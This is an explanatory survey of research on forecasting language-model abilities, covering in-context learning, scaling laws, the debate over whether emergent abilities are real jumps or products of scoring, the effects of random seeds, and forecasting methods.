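# Predicting AI Abilities That Arise from Context and Training Data

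## What in-context learning is and what predicting an ability means

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve at a task by using information in its prompt, with no change to the model. A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and the prompt is the text a user gives it to continue. If the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, a capable model can often handle the next case correctly, even when its developers never trained it on that task. In-context learning is a large part of why one model can translate, sort film reviews and write code.

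It also makes a model's abilities hard to predict. A developer chooses the training data and the model's size, but those choices don't specify which abilities the model will have. Researchers have tried to predict these abilities from smaller models, from the structure of the training data and from the early part of a training run.

### Training, loss and scaling

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how training changes them. The model reads a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The training program measures how badly those probabilities predicted the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the real text more probable. Pretraining repeats this process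 over a vast amount of text.

The measure of how badly the model did is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, and certainty costs nothing. Pretraining loss is the average over all T tokens of a text:

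loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Lower values are better, and some writers call the same quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives it for the company's own models. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a 37% chance and GPT-4 gave it 40%. The two models were very different to use, even though these percentages are close.

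Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters (or weights), data and computation. A scaling law is a formula fitted to this pattern. The best-known one is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. Developers fit the constants on small runs and then extrapolate to larger ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) reports that such curves for loss have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

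Most language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Part of each update comes from attention heads. For the current token, a head assigns a weight to every token so far and adds up information from them in those proportions. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) expresses the head's output as this weighted sum. The weights depend on the text, so the same head collects different information from different prompts. Attention is how examples in a prompt can influence the answer. The best-studied type of attention head is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to be predicted next.

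A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints to see when an ability appeared. The random seed is the number that determines a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Developers then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers), to get the post-trained model that people use. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. A prediction made from that loss therefore applies to the base model, and the post-trained model may be much more capable. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining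 loss, yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability at a fixed base-model loss rose about half as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier.

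### Learning from the prompt

Here is a prompt that teaches an invented rule:

> river: dax, candle: wug, lake: dax, torch: wug, pond:

The right continuation is "dax", because bodies of water get "dax" and sources of light get "wug". If we swap the two nonsense words throughout the examples, the right answer becomes "wug". The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference can only have come from the prompt.

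With in-weights learning, by contrast, the model solves a task using what training stored in its weights, whatever examples the prompt contains. A model can complete "The capital of Japan is" with "Tokyo" without any examples. Most real uses combine in-context and in-weights learning, which makes it easy to attribute an ability to the prompt when the model learned it in training.

The obvious way to check whether a model is learning from context is to remove the information from the prompt and see how well it does. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,899 tasks that depend on specially written or obscure material, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These scores are from early 2026, and the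 marking was strict. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, an answer counts only if it passes every item on its checklist.

Newer models are better at learning from practice. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play an obscure board game ten times and keep notes between attempts. Epoch AI compared these runs with runs of only two playthroughs to see whether the extra practice helped. In July 2026, it made no measurable difference or lowered scores. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more of the game's 21 objectives in runs of ten than in runs of two in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

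### Recognising a task and learning one

Examples in a prompt can help a model recognize a task it already knows or learn a new one. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) includes the prompt "Word: Germany Label: Berlin Word: Japan Label:", which involves task recognition. The example indicates that the user wants the country's capital, and the model's answer comes from its weights. The "pond" prompt involves task learning, because the model has to work out from the pairs themselves which nonsense word goes with which group.

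Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned this into a definition that an experiment can use. Under pure task recognition the model uses the example inputs and the example labels, but not the information about which label belongs to which input:

p(y | x, pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ)) = p(y | x, all the xᵢ, all the yᵢ)

Shuffle the labels among the examples and the prediction stays the same. Under task learning, shuffling ruins it.

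The experiment covered 16 classification datasets and three families of models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. In the first setting, the examples carried correct labels. In the second, the researchers drew the labels at random from the usual set ("positive", "negative"), so that only task recognition could help. In the third, they removed all wording that described the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. They reassigned these replacement labels for every prompt, because models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

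Accuracy with random labels was well above chance even in small models, and neither larger models nor more examples raised it much. The smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about ten points with only eight examples. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models did poorly however many examples they got, but accuracy rose steeply with model size and, in larger models, with more examples. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the largest OPT model in the study did as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary labels. Accuracy with symbols rose less steeply on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

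Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the line between task recognition and task learning can blur. A large model might be matching the new symbols to concepts it already has, which would be a sophisticated kind of task recognition. The "pond" prompt has this problem, since a model with no notion of water could not solve it. There is some evidence, though, that the distinction corresponds to something inside the network. Yang and colleagues scored attention heads on how strongly their output pointed towards the set of candidate labels and on how strongly it favoured the correct label over the others. Different heads tended to score highest on each measure, and the researchers could affect recognition and learning separately by disabling them.

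This difference matters for prediction. If a model only recognises a task, some form of that task was in its training data, and examining the data carefully enough might have revealed it. But a rule that the model learns from the prompt may not have existed when training ended.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

People call abilities like these "emergent" in two senses. In the narrow sense, which comes from Wei and colleagues, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance. The emergence point is the size at which performance first passes a stated threshold. In the broad sense, an emergent ability is any ability that was not a training target. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci attribute this usage mainly to the media in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), and describe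 it as covering everything that develops implicitly while a model learns to predict the next token.

An ability can be emergent in one sense and not in the other. Task recognition is emergent in the broad sense because no one deliberately trained models to do it, but Pan and colleagues found it in their smallest models and saw no jump. Eight-digit addition with a "scratchpad" is emergent only in the other sense. Researchers trained models directly to write out the intermediate steps, but Wei and colleagues report that the scratchpad helped only models of about 40 million parameters or more. GPT-3's three-digit arithmetic is usually considered emergent in both senses.

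A jump in the narrow sense is a problem for anyone extrapolating from small models, because the small models show a flat line. An ability that is emergent only in the broad sense may improve quite smoothly. The difficulty there is that nobody thought to measure it. (Berti and colleagues themselves favour a stricter standard than either, under which an ability is most convincingly emergent when a compact mechanism inside the network explains it. Researchers have checked few abilities against that standard.)

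### Four axes

Wei and colleagues plotted abilities against model size and training computation. In their data, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out its reasoning, beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. They added that better training data can lower such a threshold, so it is not a fixed property of the ability.

Abilities can appear with longer training as well as with larger models, and checkpoints let researchers track these changes. More training does not necessarily improve every ability. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed task recognition and task learning through pretraining. They found that the two compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

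Ability can also vary with the number of examples in the prompt, which is the easiest axis to explore because changing it requires no new training. A large model that fails with two examples may succeed with 32, so a claim that a model "cannot" do something is incomplete without the number of examples it got.

The random seed can also affect whether a model acquires an ability. Berti and colleagues list "bimodal seed distributions" among the discontinuities that remain when researchers switch to smoother measures of performance. In these distributions, runs that differ only in their seed fall into two clusters, one with the ability and one without. This also makes the effect of model size harder to judge, because large models are expensive and a study may have only one run per size, in which case a lucky seed looks the same as a size threshold.

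### What makes a forecast useful

One common way to forecast an ability is to use a scaling law to predict the planned model's loss from its training computation, then use a second fitted curve to convert that loss into a task score. The first step has a strong record, but the second is much less reliable for particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's published curve.

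Pachocki offers a prediction of this kind. OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics began with a model at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. The lead time, or gap between the forecast and the event, depends on how fast loss falls. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Going from 0.76 to the predicted range would take five or six months at the recent pace and about three years at the earlier one.

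The same numbers show why a forecast needs an error range that allows for the trend itself to change. Anyone who extended the old line in January 2026 would have been wrong about the slope by a factor of seven, and the scatter of past points around that line would have given little sign of an error that large.

Pachocki's prediction also names no specific ability, so almost any impressive result in the window could count as a success. A forecast has to be able to fail, including through false alarms, where the predicted ability never arrives. Suppose that scores on 5 out of 100 tasks will jump with the next model. Predicting a jump on every task catches all five but raises 95 false alarms, while always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but misses every jump. A forecasting method is useful only if it beats simple rules like these, or a straight line through the earlier scores,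 on models that the forecasters had not seen when they made the prediction.

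## GPT-3's arithmetic and the dispute over sudden jumps

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next token. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues tested whether it could also do arithmetic by giving it ten kinds of simple problem in ordinary language, with worked examples in the prompt. The largest model scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition. *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists its scores on longer sums as 25.5% for four digits and 9.3% for five.

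Smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) made the improvement with scale a standard example of a sudden jump, and Berti and colleagues repeat their figures: 1% accuracy with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Test loss fell smoothly as models grew. The results from the two smaller models gave little reason to expect 80% from the largest.

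The model sizes are unevenly spaced, though. Going from 6 to 13 billion parameters roughly doubles the model, while going from 13 to 175 billion multiplies it by more than thirteen, with no measurement in between. The emergence point also depends on the accuracy threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the ability emerged at 13 billion parameters, but with a threshold of 50%, it emerged somewhere between 13 and 175 billion.

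The prompt also made a large difference. The largest model got 34.2% of three-digit additions right with no examples, 65.5% with one, and about 80% with a few. The model size that addition seems to require has since fallen a lot. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested three open base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on simple addition, and they scored between 98.5% and 100%. All three are smaller than the GPT-3 model that scored 8%.

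### The case for emergence

Wei and colleagues based their narrow definition of emergence on results like this one. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion.

A lack of improvement across model sizes can easily be misread, as happened with a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance without the architectural change they had suggested.

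*137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a companion blog post by the lead author, Wei, lists the known cases. Of the 137, 67 are tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, and 51 are subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Seven are individual tasks, including GPT-3's addition, and twelve are prompting or training methods that help only large models. The total is a little high because Wei counts subjects such as international law, marketing and virology as separate abilities, though they share a question format. Of the 51 subjects, 44 emerged in the same model, DeepMind's Chinchilla at 70 billion parameters. A model that had just learned to handle the format could pass many subjects at once.

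Wei and colleagues also checked whether the jumps could come from how researchers score answers. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they measured the models' loss on the correct answers as well as the usual scores. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were flat and close to chance, so these models were getting better in a way the usual scores didn't reflect.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" argues that the way answers are scored is at best an incomplete explanation for the sudden jumps. Small errors can add up in long answers, but many of the tasks with sudden jumps are classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option. Smaller models were also improving in ways the scores didn't show, but that improvement couldn't be used to predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

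### How marking can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the marking explanation much further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They took "emergent" to mean both sharp and unpredictable, and argued that a researcher can make smooth progress look like such a jump by choosing a certain kind of score.

Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

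loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with α negative

Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, the probability of getting one token right is

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

This rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the answer has k tokens and the marker accepts it only if every token is right. If errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^k

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ k × (1 − p)

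For a five-token answer, the two measures behave like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Accuracy on the whole answer | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, p rises by the same amount and the expected number of errors falls by one. Accuracy rises 14 points in the first step and 42 in the second. The slope of p^5 is 5p^4, so a small increase in p raises accuracy about ten times as much at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.5.

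Small test sets make the effect worse. A model with p = 0.2 gets a five-token answer right about once in 3,000 attempts. On a test with 100 questions, it will almost certainly score zero and appear unable to do the task at all.

Multiple-choice questions need a different argument because the answer is a single choice. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If a model's probability for the right answer to a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The overall score jumps only if this happens on many questions at about the same model size.

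If we treat the answer to a three-digit addition as three separate digits, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit success rates of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. This is a simplification, because some sums have four digits and one token can hold several digits. For each tenfold increase in model size, the per-digit rate rises by roughly 0.6 between the first two models and 0.4 between the last two. Its growth doesn't speed up, whereas accuracy rises about three times as steeply in the second interval as in the first. On this reading, GPT-3's jump is mostly a product of all-or-nothing marking and a wide gap between model sizes.

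The same formula does badly at predicting performance on a harder task from an easier one. A per-digit accuracy of 0.93 implies about 74% on four-digit and 69% on five-digit addition, but GPT-3 got 25.5% and 9.3%. Either each digit became harder to get right as the sums grew longer, or the errors weren't independent. Schaeffer and colleagues use independence and a constant error rate as approximations, and acknowledge that both assumptions are false.

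### Tests on GPT-3 and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two examples in the prompt. The researchers collected the answers once and scored them in two ways, so any difference between the curves had to come from the scoring. As model size increased, accuracy jumped for answers four or five tokens long, while token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, improved smoothly.

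They then generated more test problems so that they could measure very low accuracies. Every model, including the smallest, did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^k implies.

They couldn't run the other models with reported jumps, so they turned to BIG-Bench's published results. If a jump is a property of the model and the task, it should appear under any reasonable measure. They gave each combination of task, measure and model family an emergence score, which is the total change in performance divided by the typical change from one model size to the next:

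emergence score = ± (highest − lowest) / √(median of the squared steps)

The sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst one. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred measures showed possible emergence. In a separate set of cases that Wei had labelled by hand, the number was 4 of 39, and two measures, exact string match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. The 92% is less striking if many BIG-Bench tasks use those two measures.

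BIG-Bench had published LaMDA's outputs, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. When they replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right answer. But Berti and colleagues note that the test covered only three tasks, and that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had shown no jump under the original score either.

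Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They trained small image networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, then counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire an ability suddenly as they grew larger. This shows that the scoring method can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported sudden abilities are mirages, and they leave open whether language models can have real ones.

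They also warn that someone who looks through enough curves should expect to find a few odd ones by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 possible combinations.

### What the critics get right

Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets partial credit because only one digit is wrong, even though the answer is off by 7,000.

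This criticism is fair if the measure is meant to show how useful a model is to a customer. It matters less for forecasting, where a measure is valuable if it improves steadily before the useful ability appears. Counting wrong digits may also reflect how models do arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* found that newer models process different digit positions along separate internal pathways, even when their tokens hold several digits. A model that gets one digit wrong may therefore have most of its pathways working.

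Schaeffer and colleagues plot the results from their larger test set on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. Berti and colleagues ask whether that isn't still a significant jump. It is significant for anyone who uses the model, but the dispute is also about whether the rise could have been predicted, and a steep curve can be predictable. Berti and colleagues make a better objection when they point out that Schaeffer and colleagues say their formula "qualitatively" matches the data but give no error bounds or statistical test of the fit.

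According to Berti and colleagues, the meta-analysis counted a result as emergent only if its emergence score, the range of the models' scores divided by the median step between them, was above 100. They give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5. If the smaller models had scored 5%, 5.5% and 6%, it would have been 170. The emergence score depends mostly on how flat the curve is before the jump, so a strict cutoff will exclude many curves that most people would call sudden. This problem doesn't affect the hand-labelled cases, which also came almost entirely from two measures.

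The most serious challenge comes from tasks where performance jumps under continuous measures, though some of these examples are weaker than they look. Berti and colleagues cite French-to-English translation, which improved suddenly under BLEU, a score based on the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. BLEU is graded, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it can also change abruptly, because a translation that shares no four-word sequence with the reference can get zero.

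Other jumps are harder to dismiss as products of the scoring method. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found jumps in exam performance under two continuous measures once pretraining loss had passed a threshold. Gu and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the mix, models memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition was visible in the validation loss itself. Rescoring the answers can't remove a jump like this, because the mirage argument assumes that the loss falls smoothly.

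### Hundreds of runs that differ only in their seed

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what scaling curves would look like with hundreds of training runs at each model size instead of one. They suspected that differences between random seeds caused many of the sudden jumps.

Suppose that a training run scores 80% if it succeeds and 0% if it fails, and that the chance of success at three model sizes is 10%, 45% and 90%. The average score over many runs rises steadily, from 8% to 36% to 72%, but a researcher who trains one model at each size will most likely see 0%, 0% and 80%.

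Training hundreds of large language models would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues began with small transformers and two artificial tasks. In the first, the model added long numbers, writing the answer backwards and using position markers as hints. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40. The researchers trained 200 models of each size, each with a different random seed. In the second task, the model counted from one number to another. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to produce sequences of 60, with 250 seeds at each size. The researchers varied depth (the number of layers) and width separately.

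At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with one group of models generalising well and another doing badly. On the counting task, seed 93 gave a sharp jump as model size increased and seed 205 gave something close to a straight line, with the same data and settings. (Using one seed across sizes is only a convention. The starting weights it gives a small network have no meaningful relation to those it gives a large one.)

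For addition, the most common score jumped sharply at a certain model size. But the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where a cluster of very successful runs appeared abruptly. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. On the counting task, one-layer models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never generalised to longer sequences, whatever the model's width.

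There may well be a minimum model size for learning the task, but it can be much smaller than the size at which the ability appears to emerge on a standard graph. Models between those two sizes can learn the task but usually don't.

The seed can also explain some cases where larger models do worse. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as the network got wider, then recovered. It fell because a smaller proportion of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

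### The Qwen2.5 experiment

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a real language model. They used the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family from Alibaba. To imitate separate training runs with less compute, they replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture in the main experiments.

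When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to 0%. At 10%, the models split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. The larger model consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU data, so raising the share of MMLU data and adding parameters had similar effects.

All-or-nothing marking could have created these clusters, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the models' loss on MMLU. They applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. If the underlying distribution for the 10% mixture had only one peak, a distance this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The same models' ordinary training loss formed a single smooth peak. The clusters also remained on the addition task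 when the researchers used the loss on the worst token in each answer.

This is good evidence against the claim that continuous measures always remove jumps. But the skill is modest. Random guessing on MMLU's four options scores 25%, so a model near 0% isn't producing valid answers, and many "successful" models were doing little better than guessing. The clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned the answer format. The 80 models were also versions of one pretrained network with new final layers, so they varied less than 80 networks pretrained from scratch would.

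A grammar experiment avoids this last problem by training 80 small models from scratch per setting. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two possible rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. A test sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" distinguishes the rules, because only the second gives a grammatical question. Three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models got 100%, but some got 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends the evidence to ten seeds at each of five sizes of the Pythia language models, and links the sudden improvements to learning particular attention patterns.

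Nobody has done this for GPT-3, whose curve has one model per size. The 13-billion-parameter model's score of 8% may have been low by chance, or nearly every such model might have scored the same.

### Thousands of models on a leaderboard

Sun and Wang (2025) studied models that other people had trained. According to Berti and colleagues, they analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They fitted flexible curves of performance against model size, allowing for differences between architectures. The curves were continuous and often wavy, with no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. Gains became unreliable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones.

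These results describe the average model of a given size, and any one model family may follow a very different pattern. If ten families each jumped suddenly from 20% to 80%, but at different sizes, their average would still rise gradually. The leaderboard models differ in training data, training length and later fine-tuning, all of which can change the size at which an ability emerges. Sun and Wang's smooth curves are therefore compatible with Zhao and colleagues' clusters, and even with Wei and colleagues' jumps. Sun and Wang's results do show that the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to what a model can do.

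### Looking for a mechanism

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think the dispute over sudden jumps is about the wrong kind of evidence. They point out that in physics, emergence means that a system has organised itself so that a simpler description predicts its behaviour. For example, engineers can describe a fluid by its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense.

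Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that does nothing useful until a programmer adds the final loop. Its performance then jumps, but nobody would call the result emergent. A language model may be similar, because training adjusts every weight to fit an enormous amount of human text. They call this a "knowledge-in" system, unlike a crystal or a gas, where complex behaviour comes from simple parts following simple rules. To call a knowledge-in system's behaviour emergent, they want evidence that the network has formed a compressed internal model and uses it to produce that behaviour.

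OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, comes close. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, although nobody had given it one. Krakauer and colleagues aren't sure it qualifies, because another group described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used the representation.

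By this standard, GPT-3's scores can't show whether its addition was emergent, however the answers are graded. That would require knowing whether the largest model had found a compact procedure for adding that the smaller ones lacked. The digit pathways found in newer models are a first step toward answering that question. But developers who want to know whether their next model will be able to do something dangerous still need an answer, whether or not the ability counts as emergent under this stricter definition.

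### What a forecaster should do

In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still reported disagreement over whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. The competing views lead to quite different forecasting methods.

If Wei and colleagues are right, flat scores among small models are almost no help in predicting how larger ones will perform. They suggest treating the tasks that current models fail as the main candidates for future emergence. This gives a forecaster a list of tasks to try on each new model, but it doesn't predict when models will succeed at them, and it will produce many false alarms.

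Schaeffer and colleagues recommend that forecasters measure something that improves gradually, such as the probability of each correct token, extend that curve, and calculate the accuracy it implies. They also recommend large test sets, so that a success rate of one in a thousand doesn't look like zero. This approach takes few resources and is often sensible. Its weak point is the conversion from token probabilities to accuracy, which fails badly between GPT-3's three-digit and four-digit sums. The approach is also hard to apply to tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing a working program, because there is no single string of tokens whose probability forecasters can track.

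An average score can hide opposing trends. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated easy questions from hard ones. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. At first the two patterns cancelled out and the overall score stayed flat. The score rose sharply when performance on easy questions began to improve for the second time. Wu and Lo use the separate curves to predict where the overall jump will occur. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise recommends checking whether an apparent jump remains after dividing the questions into groups, as well as after changing the measure or the prompt.

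On Zhao and colleagues' account, a forecast should give the probability that the next training run will produce a model with the ability, and estimate how well that model would perform. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that models of that size can't learn the task. If they learn it 20% of the time, one run will fail 80% of the time, and ten runs will all fail about 11% of the time. Developers can afford to repeat small runs but generally not the largest ones, so they would have to extrapolate the chance of success from smaller models and then train the large one once.

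Sun and Wang's averages can give a rough starting estimate for an unfamiliar model, with a wide margin of error to allow for its data and training. Krakauer and colleagues would look inside the network for the mechanism behind the ability. That could give earlier warning than any test score if the mechanism forms before the ability is useful, but the forecaster has to know what to look for. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no theory yet of which tasks a model can master just by growing and which need a change in its internal organisation.

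## A test of whether emergent abilities are only in-context learning

GPT-3's score on three-digit addition depended heavily on whether its prompt contained worked examples. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues argued that scores with examples don't measure what a model can do by itself. Worked examples show the model what to do, so a good score may reflect skill at following examples more than skill at the task.

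Much of the evidence for emergent abilities, including many entries on Wei and colleagues' list, came from few-shot prompts. Lu and colleagues treat the prompt as a confounding factor, something other than the supposed cause that could produce the result. Suppose a small model and a large one both score 25% on a four-option test without examples, and that examples raise the large model's score to 70% but don't help the small one. The large model may only have gained a general ability to use examples, but a graph of the few-shot scores would look as if the tested ability had emerged with size.

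Instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, causes a similar problem. It helps a chat model respond to a plain request. If developers train a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another and it gets good at this, they have no reason to think it learned to reason on its own. It may still be poor at other kinds of logic.

### The experiment

Lu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier researchers had reported as emergent. The models came from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) and ranged from 60 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, and prompts without examples with prompts that had a few. Each combination gives the model different help:

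| | No examples | A few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining only | Pretraining and in-context learning |
| Instruction-tuned model | Pretraining and tuning | Pretraining, tuning and in-context learning |

Lu and colleagues expected that if large models had learned to reason during pretraining, base models would show some sign of it without examples. They found almost none. According to Berti and colleagues, the models did only marginally better without examples than random guessing on all but two tasks. One exception, Hindu Knowledge, asks about Hindu mythology, so a model can answer from memory. The other, Nonsense Word Grammar, asks what grammatical role an invented word plays, which tests knowledge of language more than reasoning.

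A base model's failure is hard to interpret, though, because the model might respond to a bare question with another question instead of an answer. Examples can help it recognise the task as well as learn how to do it, and Lu and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate these effects. Pan and colleagues' results with random labels suggest that recognising the task can help a lot on its own.

Marking can also distort the results. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that common software for marking a school mathematics test took the last number in a model's output as its answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a box and then kept writing, so the software marked correct answers wrong. Examples seemed to improve the models' reasoning when they had mainly changed the format. Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by accepting answers close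 in meaning to the correct one, but this doesn't help when a model's output contains no attempt at an answer. GPT-3 got about a third of three-digit additions right without examples, so a base model can sometimes calculate from the question alone.

### Implicit in-context learning

Lu and colleagues had to explain why instruction-tuned models can solve many of these tasks without examples. They propose that tuning teaches a model to turn an instruction into something that works like a set of examples, which the model then processes with the same mechanism it uses for real ones. They call this implicit in-context learning. Another possible explanation is that the models could already reason, and tuning taught them to understand what the user wants.

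Lu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question "What is 920214*2939?", which the model might treat as though it followed a list of other multiplications with their answers. They call this picture naive and don't claim that the model literally writes such a list. The illustration also doesn't explain how the model would calculate the answer. GPT-3 got most five-digit additions wrong even with real examples in its prompt, so knowing the format of a sum is not enough to work it out.

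The paper's main test compared Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model given no examples, with a base GPT-3 model given examples. The researchers reasoned that models this different would be unlikely to solve the same tasks if each had developed its own reasoning abilities. The tasks they solved overlapped heavily, as the researchers expected if both models relied on in-context learning.

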